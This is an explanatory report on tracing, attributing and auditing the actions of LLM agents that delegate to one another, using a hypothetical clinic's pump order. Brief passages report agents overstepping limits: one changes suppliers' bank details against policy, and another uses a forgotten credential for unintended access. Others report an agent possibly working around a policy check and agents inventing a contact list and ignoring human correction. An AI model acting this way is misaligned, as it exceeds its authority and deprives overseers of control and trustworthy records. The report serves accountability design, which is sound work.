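# Accountability for LLM agents in multi-agent systems: tracing actions, attributing responsibility and arbitrating disputes

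## LLM agents working together, and why responsibility is hard to place

Accountability for LLM agents is the ability to establish, after the agents have acted, whether they followed the rules and who must answer for what they did. An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks such as placing orders, sending messages and changing records. Agents also hand work to one another, sometimes between companies, so a mistake can pass through several of them before a person notices it. Companies, hospitals and armies have always had to work out who among many people caused a loss, and agents change only some parts of that problem.

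### What an agent is, and how agents delegate

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute analysis for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with two added layers of software. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and access to services. Together they let the agent work in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. Under this definition, a program without the loop is not an agent, however good its language model. The harness can also pause the loop until a human approves the next step, so an agent's independence depends partly on how someone configured it.

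A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose outputs affect one another. The agents may exchange messages or only read and write the same file. Many copies of one agent design can run at once. Each running copy, or instance, has its own context (the instructions, messages and results it is working from) and behaves as a separate agent. An orchestrator agent commonly splits a task and passes the pieces to other agents; commercial coding agents already start worker agents this way. A delegation chain is the sequence of grants that passes authority from a person to an agent, and on to further agents or tools.

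Two open standards support these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies and software frameworks find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. An agent using A2A publishes an "agent card" that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Another agent reads the card and delegates a task without a human arranging the handoff.

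Adoption figures for MCP and A2A are large. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, and *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A. However, an organisation can support a standard without running a system that relies on it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A, lists production use in supply chains and financial services, but Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Most ran productivity agents for their own staff, or narrow customer-facing agents that worked one at a time.

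Every agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it uses. The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it into use. One company can hold several of these roles or share a role with others. A hospital might rent an agent from a supplier that built it on another firm's model, and the supplier's engineers might adapt it inside the hospital's systems. If that agent makes a serious mistake, all three organisations will have influenced its behaviour.

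### The pump order

A hypothetical purchase illustrates the difficulty. A clinic in the United States needs 40 pumps that run on 120 volts, the US standard. Its planning agent writes the specification and delegates the purchase to its buying agent. The buying agent asks a US supplier's sales agent about a particular model. The sales agent replies that the pump runs on 120 volts, but it actually needs 230. The buying agent orders 40 at $200 each, for a total of $8,000. The clinic also has a checking agent that is supposed to compare orders with the specification, but it does not flag the mismatch. When the pumps arrive, the clinic cannot use them.

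Agents already handle one side of some negotiations. Reid and colleagues give the example of Pactum, a company whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within limits that Walmart sets. People still negotiate for the suppliers.

The clinic is the principal and deployer of three of the agents, and the supplier is both for the fourth. The sales agent is the most obvious one to blame because it made the false statement, but the buying agent accepted that statement without asking for a data sheet, and the checking agent, which existed to catch this kind of error, did not object. A true answer from the sales agent or an objection from the checking agent would have prevented the loss. People also contributed, since someone wrote the agents' instructions, someone chose the models, and someone at the clinic decided that an $8,000 order needed no human signature. Political theorists call it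 the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that each can blame another, and no one's share looks large enough to justify holding them responsible. Responsibility may also come in degrees, which raises the question of how to measure each share.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and, if it didn't, who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do that. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened from the evidence and checking it against the rules.

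A clinic manager who reads through the agents' messages about the pump order is auditing. How much the manager can learn depends on what records the two companies' systems kept and whether anyone could have altered them since. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, from recovering individual actions to the integrity of the evidence. They distinguish it from observability, the ordinary engineering practice of tracing what software does. A dashboard can show that the buying agent placed an order without showing who approved it, which agent asked for it or whether the entry is genuine.

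Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This follows almost directly from their definition of accountability, because an auditor cannot reach a verdict without evidence. Legal liability, a duty to compensate or be penalised, can require less evidence. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that when courts cannot separate the causes of a harm, they may hold each party liable for all of it. A clinic could recover its money this way and still not know which agent to repair.

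### Where responsibility gets lost

Some of the obstacles, such as loose wording, also arise when people delegate work to each other. Agents often pass work on in free text, where a missing detail is easy to overlook. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that forwards a contractor's request for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with a blank field for the departure airport, the booking agent would have stopped and asked. Reid and colleagues also cite an empirical study in which about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from this kind of miscoordination, including cases where an agent withheld information or did not ask for clarification.

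A form would only partly help the clinic. A field marked "voltage" would give the checking agent a number to compare with the specification and leave a clear record of what the supplier promised, but the sales agent could still enter the wrong number. Two companies can also mean different things by the same field. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples.

Evidence split between companies is another old difficulty. The clinic's logs contain the answer that its buying agent received. Only the supplier's logs can show what product data the sales agent had, and so whether it misread a correct catalogue or repeated a false one. A2A lets agents delegate subtasks without sharing internal memory, which the Linux Foundation presents as an advantage. This protects business secrets, but it also means that neither side can explain the other's conduct from its own records. Nian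 and colleagues describe how records can become incomplete even before a dispute begins. Agent A delegates to agent B, B uses a third party's add-on, and the add-on calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. People then copy the output into emails and reports, which removes the technical details of where it came from. In the end, perhaps no single party holds the whole trace, meaning the linked records of one task's steps across agents and tools.

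Distance between the principal and the subagents also makes responsibility harder to place. A person who instructs an orchestrator may never see its exchanges with the subagents. Gabison and Xian argue that subagents are harder for the principal to monitor and control, and that placing liability on the orchestrator alone would give nobody a reason to improve them.

Organisations have long handled much of this by limiting what each role may do, separating the person who starts a payment from the person who approves it, maintaining audit trails and investigating suppliers before buying from them. Reid and colleagues think companies can extend these practices to agents without reinventing them. The clinic has done so by giving the buying and the checking to different agents.

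### What agents add

Separation of duties works among people because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time, but this is less true of agents. Kim and colleagues, whose results Reid and colleagues report, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the clinic's buying and checking agents run on one model, they probably share even more blind spots, and the second agent provides less of a check than their separate roles imply. A flaw in one design also recurs in every instance of it, so the supplier's sales agent may be giving the same false voltage to every customer who asks.

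Instances are also short-lived. A lawyer can question a human sales clerk a month after the call, but the instance that answered the clinic may have ended within minutes, and anything not recorded at the time is probably lost. A new instance of the same design, with a different context, might answer the same question differently. Dismissal and personal liability, which discipline employees, do not apply to an instance.

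Agents act so quickly that they remove the pauses in which people used to catch mistakes. Two agents can settle an order before anyone at the clinic knows that negotiations have begun. Adding a human approver helps less than it seems to when the volume is high, because reviewers who face a stream of requests come to trust the automated output and approve by reflex. They may barely check what they sign. Once the supplier ships the pumps, the clinic cannot reverse the deal alone. It needs the supplier's cooperation, the terms of a contract or a court, all of which work more slowly than the agents did.

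Some failures are not caused by a single agent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chats and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet found nothing and created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. o3 invented the list, but the agents would not have lost those days without Sonnet's file, the shared storage and the other agents' trust in the file. The error spread even though the agents came from different developers.

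Responsibility would be harder to place if the sales agent in the pump order had written "standard voltage", meaning the standard in the pump's country of manufacture. The buying agent reads this as 120 volts, and the checking agent finds "standard voltage" in both documents and passes the order. Each step is defensible, but the buyer still gets pumps it can't use. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. No single step is decisive, so an investigator can attribute the outcome only to the participating agents together. They distinguish this from cases where the record is incomplete, and from cases where the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify. Human institutions also produce such outcomes, including bank runs. LLM agents differ mostly in how fast they can produce them and in how many ordinary transactions.

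### Three tiers of governance

How much anyone can do about these problems depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. If the clinic's three agents alone had caused the loss, the clinic could read all their logs, rewrite their instructions, shut any of them down and name an employee to answer for each. This holds even if an outside vendor runs the model, because the clinic and the vendor are then jointly deploying one agent.

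In federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, either by agreement among themselves or as the terms of a platform. The clinic and the supplier might both trade through an online marketplace. The clinic then controls only its own agents, and cannot inspect the supplier's sales agent or correct its instructions. The marketplace can require a common message format, verified identities, shared logs and a dispute procedure for exchanges between the two companies, but each company still designs and runs its own agents.

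Open environments have no common authority. The clinic's buying agent finds the sales agent on the public internet, and nobody vouches for either of them. The clinic can still limit what its own agent may spend and have it treat every outside claim as unverified. But the clinic cannot make the other side keep records or prove who it is, and an agent that behaves badly can come back under a new name. Voluntary identity standards cover only the companies that adopt them. Ordinary law still applies to the businesses involved, as US law does to a sale between two US companies, but it is of little use to a clinic that cannot find out which company it dealt with.

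A company can also change tiers without meaning to. If it builds a service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern.

### From a useless delivery to a remedy

For the clinic to recover its $8,000 from whoever should pay, several steps have to succeed, and a failure at one weakens those after it. The clinic must link the sales agent to the company behind it and show that its own buying agent had authority to order. Both companies need records of what their agents did that the other side has reason to trust. If the records have gaps, an investigator has to reconstruct the incident from what remains. The investigator then has to identify the agent and the step that made the purchase fail. If several agents contributed, someone has to divide the responsibility among them. The law then determines which people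 or companies owe anything, since an agent cannot pay. If the clinic and the supplier still disagree, they need a dispute procedure and an arbitrator, human or AI, whose decision binds them both. Finally, the outcome has to be enforced, so that the supplier refunds the money or faces a penalty. Other buyers may also learn to check what its sales agent tells them.

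## Linking an agent to the person or company behind it

To recover its $8,000, the clinic first has to show that the sales agent belonged to the supplier. A company name and logo on the agent's messages are weak evidence, because anyone can copy them. The usual technical solution is a credential, a digital statement that ties an agent's cryptographic key to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. Websites and banks have used similar credentials for decades. They are harder to use with agents, which may run for only a few minutes, pass work to other agents and use the passwords of the people they work for.

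### How a credential works

A digital signature uses a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which the signer gives out. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since. But the keys are only long numbers and don't show who owns them, so an issuer vouches for the owner's identity.

The supplier could obtain a credential for its sales agent, and use it, in five steps:

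1. An issuer, such as an online marketplace, checks that the supplier is a real company and that the person applying can act for it.
2. The supplier creates a pair of keys for the agent and sends the issuer the public one.
3. The issuer signs a credential containing the supplier's name, the agent's public key, an expiry date and the agent's scope, meaning what it may do.
4. The sales agent sends the credential to the clinic's buying agent and signs its messages, including the one about the voltage.
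5. The clinic's software confirms that it trusts the issuer and checks both signatures, the issuer's and the agent's. It also checks that the scope covers sales, that the expiry date has not passed and that the issuer has not revoked the credential.

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. If the supplier learned at noon that its agent was giving out false voltages, it could ask the issuer to add the agent's credential to a public list of cancelled ones. A customer that had checked the list at 11:55 would not know about the cancellation until it checked again. Credentials that expire within minutes shorten this delay, but the issuer has to keep renewing them.

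The supplier would run the same checks on the clinic's buying agent. Each company would then hold signed messages from the other that it could show to an outsider, so the supplier could hardly deny that its agent had promised 120 volts. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation.

### Model, product, instance and principal

"The sales agent" can refer to the underlying language model, to the product the supplier deploys, or to one of perhaps hundreds of running instances. All of them act for the supplier, their principal.

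The clinic needs to identify the principal to get its money back. An engineer looking for other customers who received the wrong voltage needs the product version, while an instance identifier leads to the logs of one conversation. If the fault lies in the model, other companies' agents may share it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, argues for putting most of this information into a single identity that binds together an agent's operator, network address, model or software version, control over money, permitted tasks and past behaviour.

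An issuer can verify some of these details more easily than others. It can look up the operator in a company register. The model is harder to verify, because the supplier could replace it and keep the same key, and every signature would still pass the check.

Standards engineers are still working out which identity a service needs to see. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, the digital identity consultant Flanagan (2026) describes a debate about OAuth at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The OAuth standard lets a user give an app limited access to an account without handing over the password. According to Flanagan, engineers have not always separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance. The difference matters more once an agent can start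 its own subagents.

Many agents have no identity of their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own login details with agents. If the clinic's manager did this, the records would show that the manager ordered the pumps, and an investigator could not tell the manager's actions from the agent's. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it.

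Companies can already do much of this for their own agents. OAuth grants limited access, and the SPIFFE standard gives each running program an identity. Consumer agents are harder to link to their users, because a shop has little control over the agent a customer sends and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is looking at credentials that would bind an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

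### Passing authority along a chain

A credential can show that the buying agent works for the clinic without showing that it is authorized to spend $8,000. That authority has to come from someone who holds it, through a delegation chain that leads back to a person.

Suppose the clinic's purchasing manager may spend up to $20,000 on equipment. The manager signs a mandate, which states what an agent may do on the clinic's behalf. This mandate lets the planning agent buy 120-volt pumps for up to $10,000 by Friday. The planning agent then signs a narrower grant that lets the buying agent buy 40 pumps for at most $9,000 by Thursday. Let A₀, A₁ and A₂ be the sets of actions permitted to the manager, the planning agent and the buying agent. In a sound chain, A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀, so each agent may do only what the one before it in the chain was permitted to do.

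The supplier's software can check each grant in the chain, back to the manager's. If an intruder changes $9,000 to $90,000, the planning agent's signature becomes invalid. If the planning agent itself signs for $90,000, the signature is valid, but the software rejects the order because the amount exceeds the manager's $10,000 limit.

Checking each grant separately can still miss an overspend. The planning agent could start two buying agents and give each $9,000. Both grants fall within the $10,000 limit, but together the agents could spend $18,000. To prevent this, someone has to keep a running total and check every purchase against it.

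Chains also fail when an agent wrongly assumes that an earlier one had approval. Suppose the manager had allowed the planning agent only to collect quotes, but it tells the buying agent to "order 40 of these". The buying agent, which has its own authority to pay, takes this as approved. The supplier finds that the buying agent's credential is genuine and covers the amount, so the purchase goes through although nobody authorised it. Computer scientists call a program like the buying agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

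*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that connects a purchasing agent to an existing account with broad permissions, without making any named employee responsible for the agent. The agent places orders that break company policy. It also changes suppliers' bank details during a routine to "fix" data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically.

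A safer buying agent would refuse any request without a signed grant. Ordinary code should check for the grant, since a language model may accept an unsupported claim that the manager has approved the request.

Several draft standards would carry this information between systems. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, which would pass details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents and help ensure that the authorisation narrows at each handoff. WorkOS, which sells identity software, reads NIST's earlier concept paper as leaving open the case where one agent starts a second, which calls a third.

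### From research designs to payment mandates

Two research groups set out much of the basic design. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposed giving each instance of an AI system an identifier, linked to information that a counterparty or investigator could look up. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) included these identifiers in a wider set of shared systems, outside the agents, for attributing actions, shaping interactions and remedying harm. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, extends OAuth and related standards with one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that records what the user has delegated. According to a summary from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the aim is to let people restrict what their agents may do while keeping clear chains of accountability.

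The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed mandates to shopping. In the version Google published then, an intent mandate records what the user wants and the limits they set, and a cart mandate records approval of particular goods at a particular price. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

For the pump order, the intent mandate would have specified 120 volts, and the cart mandate would have listed a model number and the $8,000 price. If the supplier's catalogue correctly gave 230 volts, ordinary software could have compared that figure with the intent mandate and stopped the sale, whatever the sales agent had said. If the catalogue was wrong, the order would have passed this check, but the clinic could still have proved that it asked for 120-volt pumps.

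In *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 as of early 2026. They judged the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, to be the most mature of the protocols they reviewed, with a live deployment. It standardises how a service requests a payment and how an agent pays and gets a receipt.

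Card companies are trying to close the same gap. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for feedback. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. A bank handling a disputed payment may therefore know that an agent made it but not what the agent was instructed to do.

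Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlined a possible NIST project on applying identity standards to agents. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In October, NIST followed its August post with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, replaces the February draft's "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The page still invites comments to inform a draft project description.

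### An open registry and its empty entries

Outsiders can't count companies' internal credentials, but they can count the registrations in the ERC-8004 registries. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for listing agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. For their academic study *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration on three of these networks from the launch on January 29, 2026 to May 13.

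Anyone can register an agent. The identity registry assigns it a numbered token that the owner can sell or give away. The token can point to a file stored elsewhere that describes the agent and lists the addresses where others can reach it. A second registry holds customers' ratings. The design also includes a validation registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it on the networks they studied.

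ERC-8004 omits the first step of the credential process, in which an issuer checks the principal. Registration ties an agent to a wallet (the account that controls the token), but the wallet's owner can remain unknown. If the supplier's sales agent were registered, the clinic would know which wallet controlled it but might not know whom to sue. The wallet's owner could also sell the agent's identity after the pumps shipped.

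Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 registrations, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one address where the agent could be reached. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but most of those files listed no address. On Ethereum, 1% of wallets held 58.5% of the registered agents.

A second count, *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), also found that having many identities did not mean active use. BNB Smart Chain had the most registrations but only about one rating for every twenty of them.

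Cheap registration also lets one actor pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open a second wallet and rate it from there. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. They inferred this from patterns of activity, because the ledger does not show who controls a wallet. Even so, the results suggest that buyers should not assume favourable ratings are independent.

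Charging more for each identity would make the attack more expensive, but it would also burden honest newcomers. An issuer that checks principals could instead limit how many identities each one gets. But ERC-8004 appeals to its supporters because anyone can join without permission, and requiring an issuer's approval would end that.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature on the message "this pump runs on 120 volts" proves that someone used the sales agent's key to sign it, but the message is false because the pump needs 230 volts. A credential also does not show that an agent behaves well. Together, the signature and credential give the clinic a company to pursue and evidence of what that company's agent promised.

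Even the link to the company weakens if someone steals the key. Many agents don't sign their requests and instead send an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. NIST notes that people often leave these strings unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent with a difficult task may also find a forgotten credential and use it to get access that nobody meant to give it.

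Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September 2026, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers. Theft matters for accountability because principals can use it as an excuse. The supplier could say that an intruder had used its key to send the false voltage, and the clinic would need other evidence, such as tamper-evident records, to disprove this.

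Signatures also help only when both sides trust the same issuer. A marketplace can choose one for its members, but two agents that meet on the open internet may have no issuer in common. Web browsers solved part of this problem by shipping with lists of trusted certificate authorities. But Xiong and colleagues point out that the certificates these authorities issue authenticate web domains and give no information about conduct.

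Governments might supply some of the missing trust. *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance and the WE BUILD group see the European Union's digital identity wallets as a foundation for agent commerce. Such a wallet could link an agent to a person whose identity a government has already checked. The US government has no unified system even for its own agencies' agents, according to an official cited in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026). Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure their recommended controls need.

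Competing systems add to the difficulty. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one payment protocol to win, because probably none will. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes an effort to connect three of them. Information can still be lost in translation between systems. If the clinic's mandate has a field for voltage and the supplier's format does not, the requirement could disappear while the signatures and spending limits remain valid.

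### Privacy and the case for pseudonyms

People have ordinary reasons for not wanting everything their agents do traced to them. Flanagan mentions using an agent because of a disability, managing a medical condition or looking for new work without telling current clients. Websites already track the pages people visit, but an agent's instructions can also reveal what someone is trying to achieve. In one of her examples, a traveller asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and arrives in time for a job interview that their current employer must not hear about. No single company needs all of that information, but if the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what each of them knew.

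Businesses have secrets of this kind too. If the supplier saw the clinic's mandate to buy 40 pumps for up to $9,000 in total, it would learn that the clinic could pay $225 a pump, $25 more than the asking price.

One reply is that a counterparty often needs proof of an agent's authority but not a name. Flanagan notes that a service can verify an agent's permission without learning who granted it. The clinic's bank could confirm that an $8,000 order was within the limit without disclosing the limit. An agent could also use a different identifier with each company, so two companies comparing their records would find no match.

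This protects honest users, but also anyone who causes harm and disappears. A pseudonymous credential that an authority can open later is a compromise. The issuer checks the principal's identity and gives the agent a pseudonym, much as a car carries a number plate while the registration office keeps the owner's name. If the agent causes harm, a court or another agreed body can order the issuer to reveal the principal.

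The simplest version relies on a list that matches names to pseudonyms, which the issuer could misuse and hackers could steal. Group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, are an alternative. A member signs on behalf of a group, and anyone can verify that some member signed without learning which one. Only the holder of an opening key can identify the signer. Several organisations can each hold part of that key so that none can use it alone.

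Someone would still have to decide how much evidence of harm justifies opening a credential. If a complaint is enough, a company could use complaints to unmask its critics or its competitors' customers. If a court order is required, an $8,000 loss might not be worth the cost of finding out whom to sue. Opening the credential also gives the right name only if the issuer properly checked the holder's identity.

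The supplier has a weaker claim to anonymity than the traveller because it sells equipment to the public, and buyers have good reason to know before paying who will answer for a defect. A marketplace could therefore require sellers' agents to name their principals while letting individual buyers use pseudonyms.

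## Recording what agents do in a form others can trust

Once the clinic has linked the sales agent to the supplier, it has to show what the agents did. Its main evidence is the trace of the pump order. Engineers have long used such traces to record the steps of ordinary software. Convincing an outsider is harder, because they may suspect either company of changing its records after the dispute began.

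### How a trace is built

A trace consists of events, such as an agent sending a message or calling a tool. The software around the agent records each event as it happens, with the time, the agent's identifier, the input and the result. Engineers group the events of one operation into a span, which has a start and an end. When one operation starts another, the new span stores the older span's identifier as its parent identifier. Every span in the task also carries the same trace identifier, so an investigator can collect the spans from several agents' logs and use the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

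The clinic's trace of the pump order might look like this:

| Step | Parent | Agent | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Planning | Starts the task | 40 pumps, 120 volts, up to $10,000, manager's mandate attached |
| 2 | 1 | Planning | Hands off to buying agent | 40 pumps, 120 volts, up to $9,000 |
| 3 | 2 | Buying | Asks the supplier's sales agent | "Does this model run on 120 volts?" |
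| 4 | 3 | Sales (supplier) | Replies | "Yes, 120 volts", signed |
| 5 | 2 | Buying | Sends the order for checking | Draft order and specification |
| 6 | 5 | Checking | Returns a result | Pass |
| 7 | 2 | Buying | Places the order | 40 pumps at $200, total $8,000, no human approval required |

The parent column lets a reader work back from the order in step 7 to the handoff in step 2 and the manager's mandate in step 1. The trace also preserves the supplier's promise. But step 6 contains only the word "pass", so a reader cannot tell whether the checking agent compared the voltages or only the prices.

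Retries and approvals need their own entries in the log. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent changes the text, a person approves the new version, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the check ever blocked the agent, or whether the agent then corrected the problem or found a way around the check. According to Nian and colleagues, current traces rarely mark retries, approvals and handoffs as separate phases.

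Agents from different vendors also need to describe the same event in the same way. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for software traces, has conventions for naming AI agents' operations, such as invoking an agent, calling a model and running a tool, and details such as the agent's identifier and the model used. OpenTelemetry normally links steps through Trace Context, a web standard that puts the trace identifier and the parent step's identifier in the header of each request. If the buying agent sends this header with its question, the supplier's software can attach its steps to the clinic's trace. If the supplier instead ignores the header and starts a new trace, an investigator has to match the two companies' messages by time and content.

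OpenTelemetry's conventions make it optional to record prompts, tool arguments and tool results, because these often contain confidential data. With the option off, the clinic's trace would show that the buying agent contacted the supplier at 10:14 and waited two seconds. An engineer could use that to find a slow server, but the trace would not include the promise of 120 volts.

Even a full trace shows the order of events more clearly than the reasons for them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influenced a decision from evidence that supports it. A false item in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without justifying it. Software can record that the buying agent read the sales agent's reply before ordering, but someone still has to judge whether an unsupported reply was good enough evidence for an $8,000 purchase.

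### Structured handoffs

A trace is easier to check when agents pass work to each other in a fixed format. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested this with three agents in sequence. A Planner proposed an answer, an Executor saw that answer and worked on the problem, and a Critic reviewed the result and could replace it. Barrak assigned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model to these roles in eight arrangements. Each arrangement answered 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardized exams.

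Barrak compared two versions of the pipeline. In the simple version, each agent passed its answer to the next. The "accountable" version validated each output, passed it on in a consistent format and saved the answer at every stage. Comparing the saved answers with the correct one showed where an error began. If the Planner was right and the Executor changed the answer to a wrong one that the Critic kept, the Executor had introduced the error. Under this rule, the buying agent would be blamed for the mistake in the pump order, because the planning agent had correctly specified 120 volts. The checking agent would not be blamed for missing it.

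The accountable version was more accurate in 17 of the 24 comparisons, less accurate in five and equal in two. The largest gain came from three Claude agents on the programming questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. On the logic questions, the largest gain was about seven percentage points.

The handoff format probably explains only part of the improvement. Claude answered 54% of the programming questions correctly when it worked alone, but about 96% as the Planner in the accountable pipeline, before any handoff. Most of that gain must therefore come from something else, perhaps the wording of the prompt or the way the software read the answers. The later agents made a clearer difference on the exam questions. GPT-4o got about 40% of them wrong as the Planner, but a pipeline of three GPT-4o agents got only 23% wrong.

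The accountable pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model and were often much slower, with median times of 20 to 25 seconds for the heavier ones. The best of them beat Gemini working alone by about one percentage point on two sets of questions and tied with it on the third. The record of who changed what is therefore a stronger reason to use such a pipeline than the gain in accuracy. Barrak could assign blame automatically because every question had a known answer. The clinic has no answer key when it places the order, and learns the correct voltage only when the pumps arrive.

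### What a record has to contain

Nian and colleagues describe the result of an audit as a verdict with five parts, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Each part depends on one of their five dimensions of auditability:

| Dimension | Part of the verdict | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s, the action | The order for 40 pumps of a particular model |
| Lifecycle coverage | c, the context | The question to the supplier, the check, and any retries or approvals |
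| Policy checkability | ν, whether the action complied | Whether the order met the clinic's purchasing rules |
| Responsibility attribution | r, the chain of responsibility | The buying agent, the planning agent and the manager |
| Evidence integrity | σ, the protection of the record | Whether anyone could have changed the log unnoticed |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary details kept for each one. A log can do well on only one of these measures. If the clinic's log listed all seven steps but kept only one of the four details needed for each, it would score 100% on the first and 25% on the second. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how high the minimum scores should be, so a company has to choose its own.

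Their main formal result concerns logs that lack the details needed to check a rule. An auditor who checks a rule against a log may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log has too little information to tell. Suppose the clinic requires its buying agent to obtain a data sheet before ordering equipment. To check this rule, an auditor needs to know which documents the agent received and when. If the log format has no field for documents, the auditor cannot determine whether any order complied.

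Let π be the rule, F the set of fields needed to check it and L the log. If some field f in F is missing from every recorded step that could bear on the rule, then π(L) = ⊥, where ⊥ means undecidable, because a decision needs every field in F. Logging ten million more orders in the same format would not help. A blank field differs from a missing one, since an entry reading "documents received: none" would show a violation, as long as the software fills in that field reliably.

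This result applies to rules that a computer can check from specific fields. A rule such as "do not accept implausible claims from suppliers" requires judgment, and no fixed list of fields would settle every case.

### How common the gaps are, and what logging costs

Nobody has measured how many deployed agents keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They scanned six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, using Agent Audit, which searches source code for patterns associated with security weaknesses without running it. The scan reported 617 findings and rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model.

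Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. For example, an attacker who can make an agent run any command may also be able to change the agent's log. But the scan did not examine logs, and some of the 617 findings may be false positives. When the same group used a later version of the tool to scan OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, the tool produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked 615 of them as likely false positives.

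Evidence that logging adds little delay comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. Aegis checks each call against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

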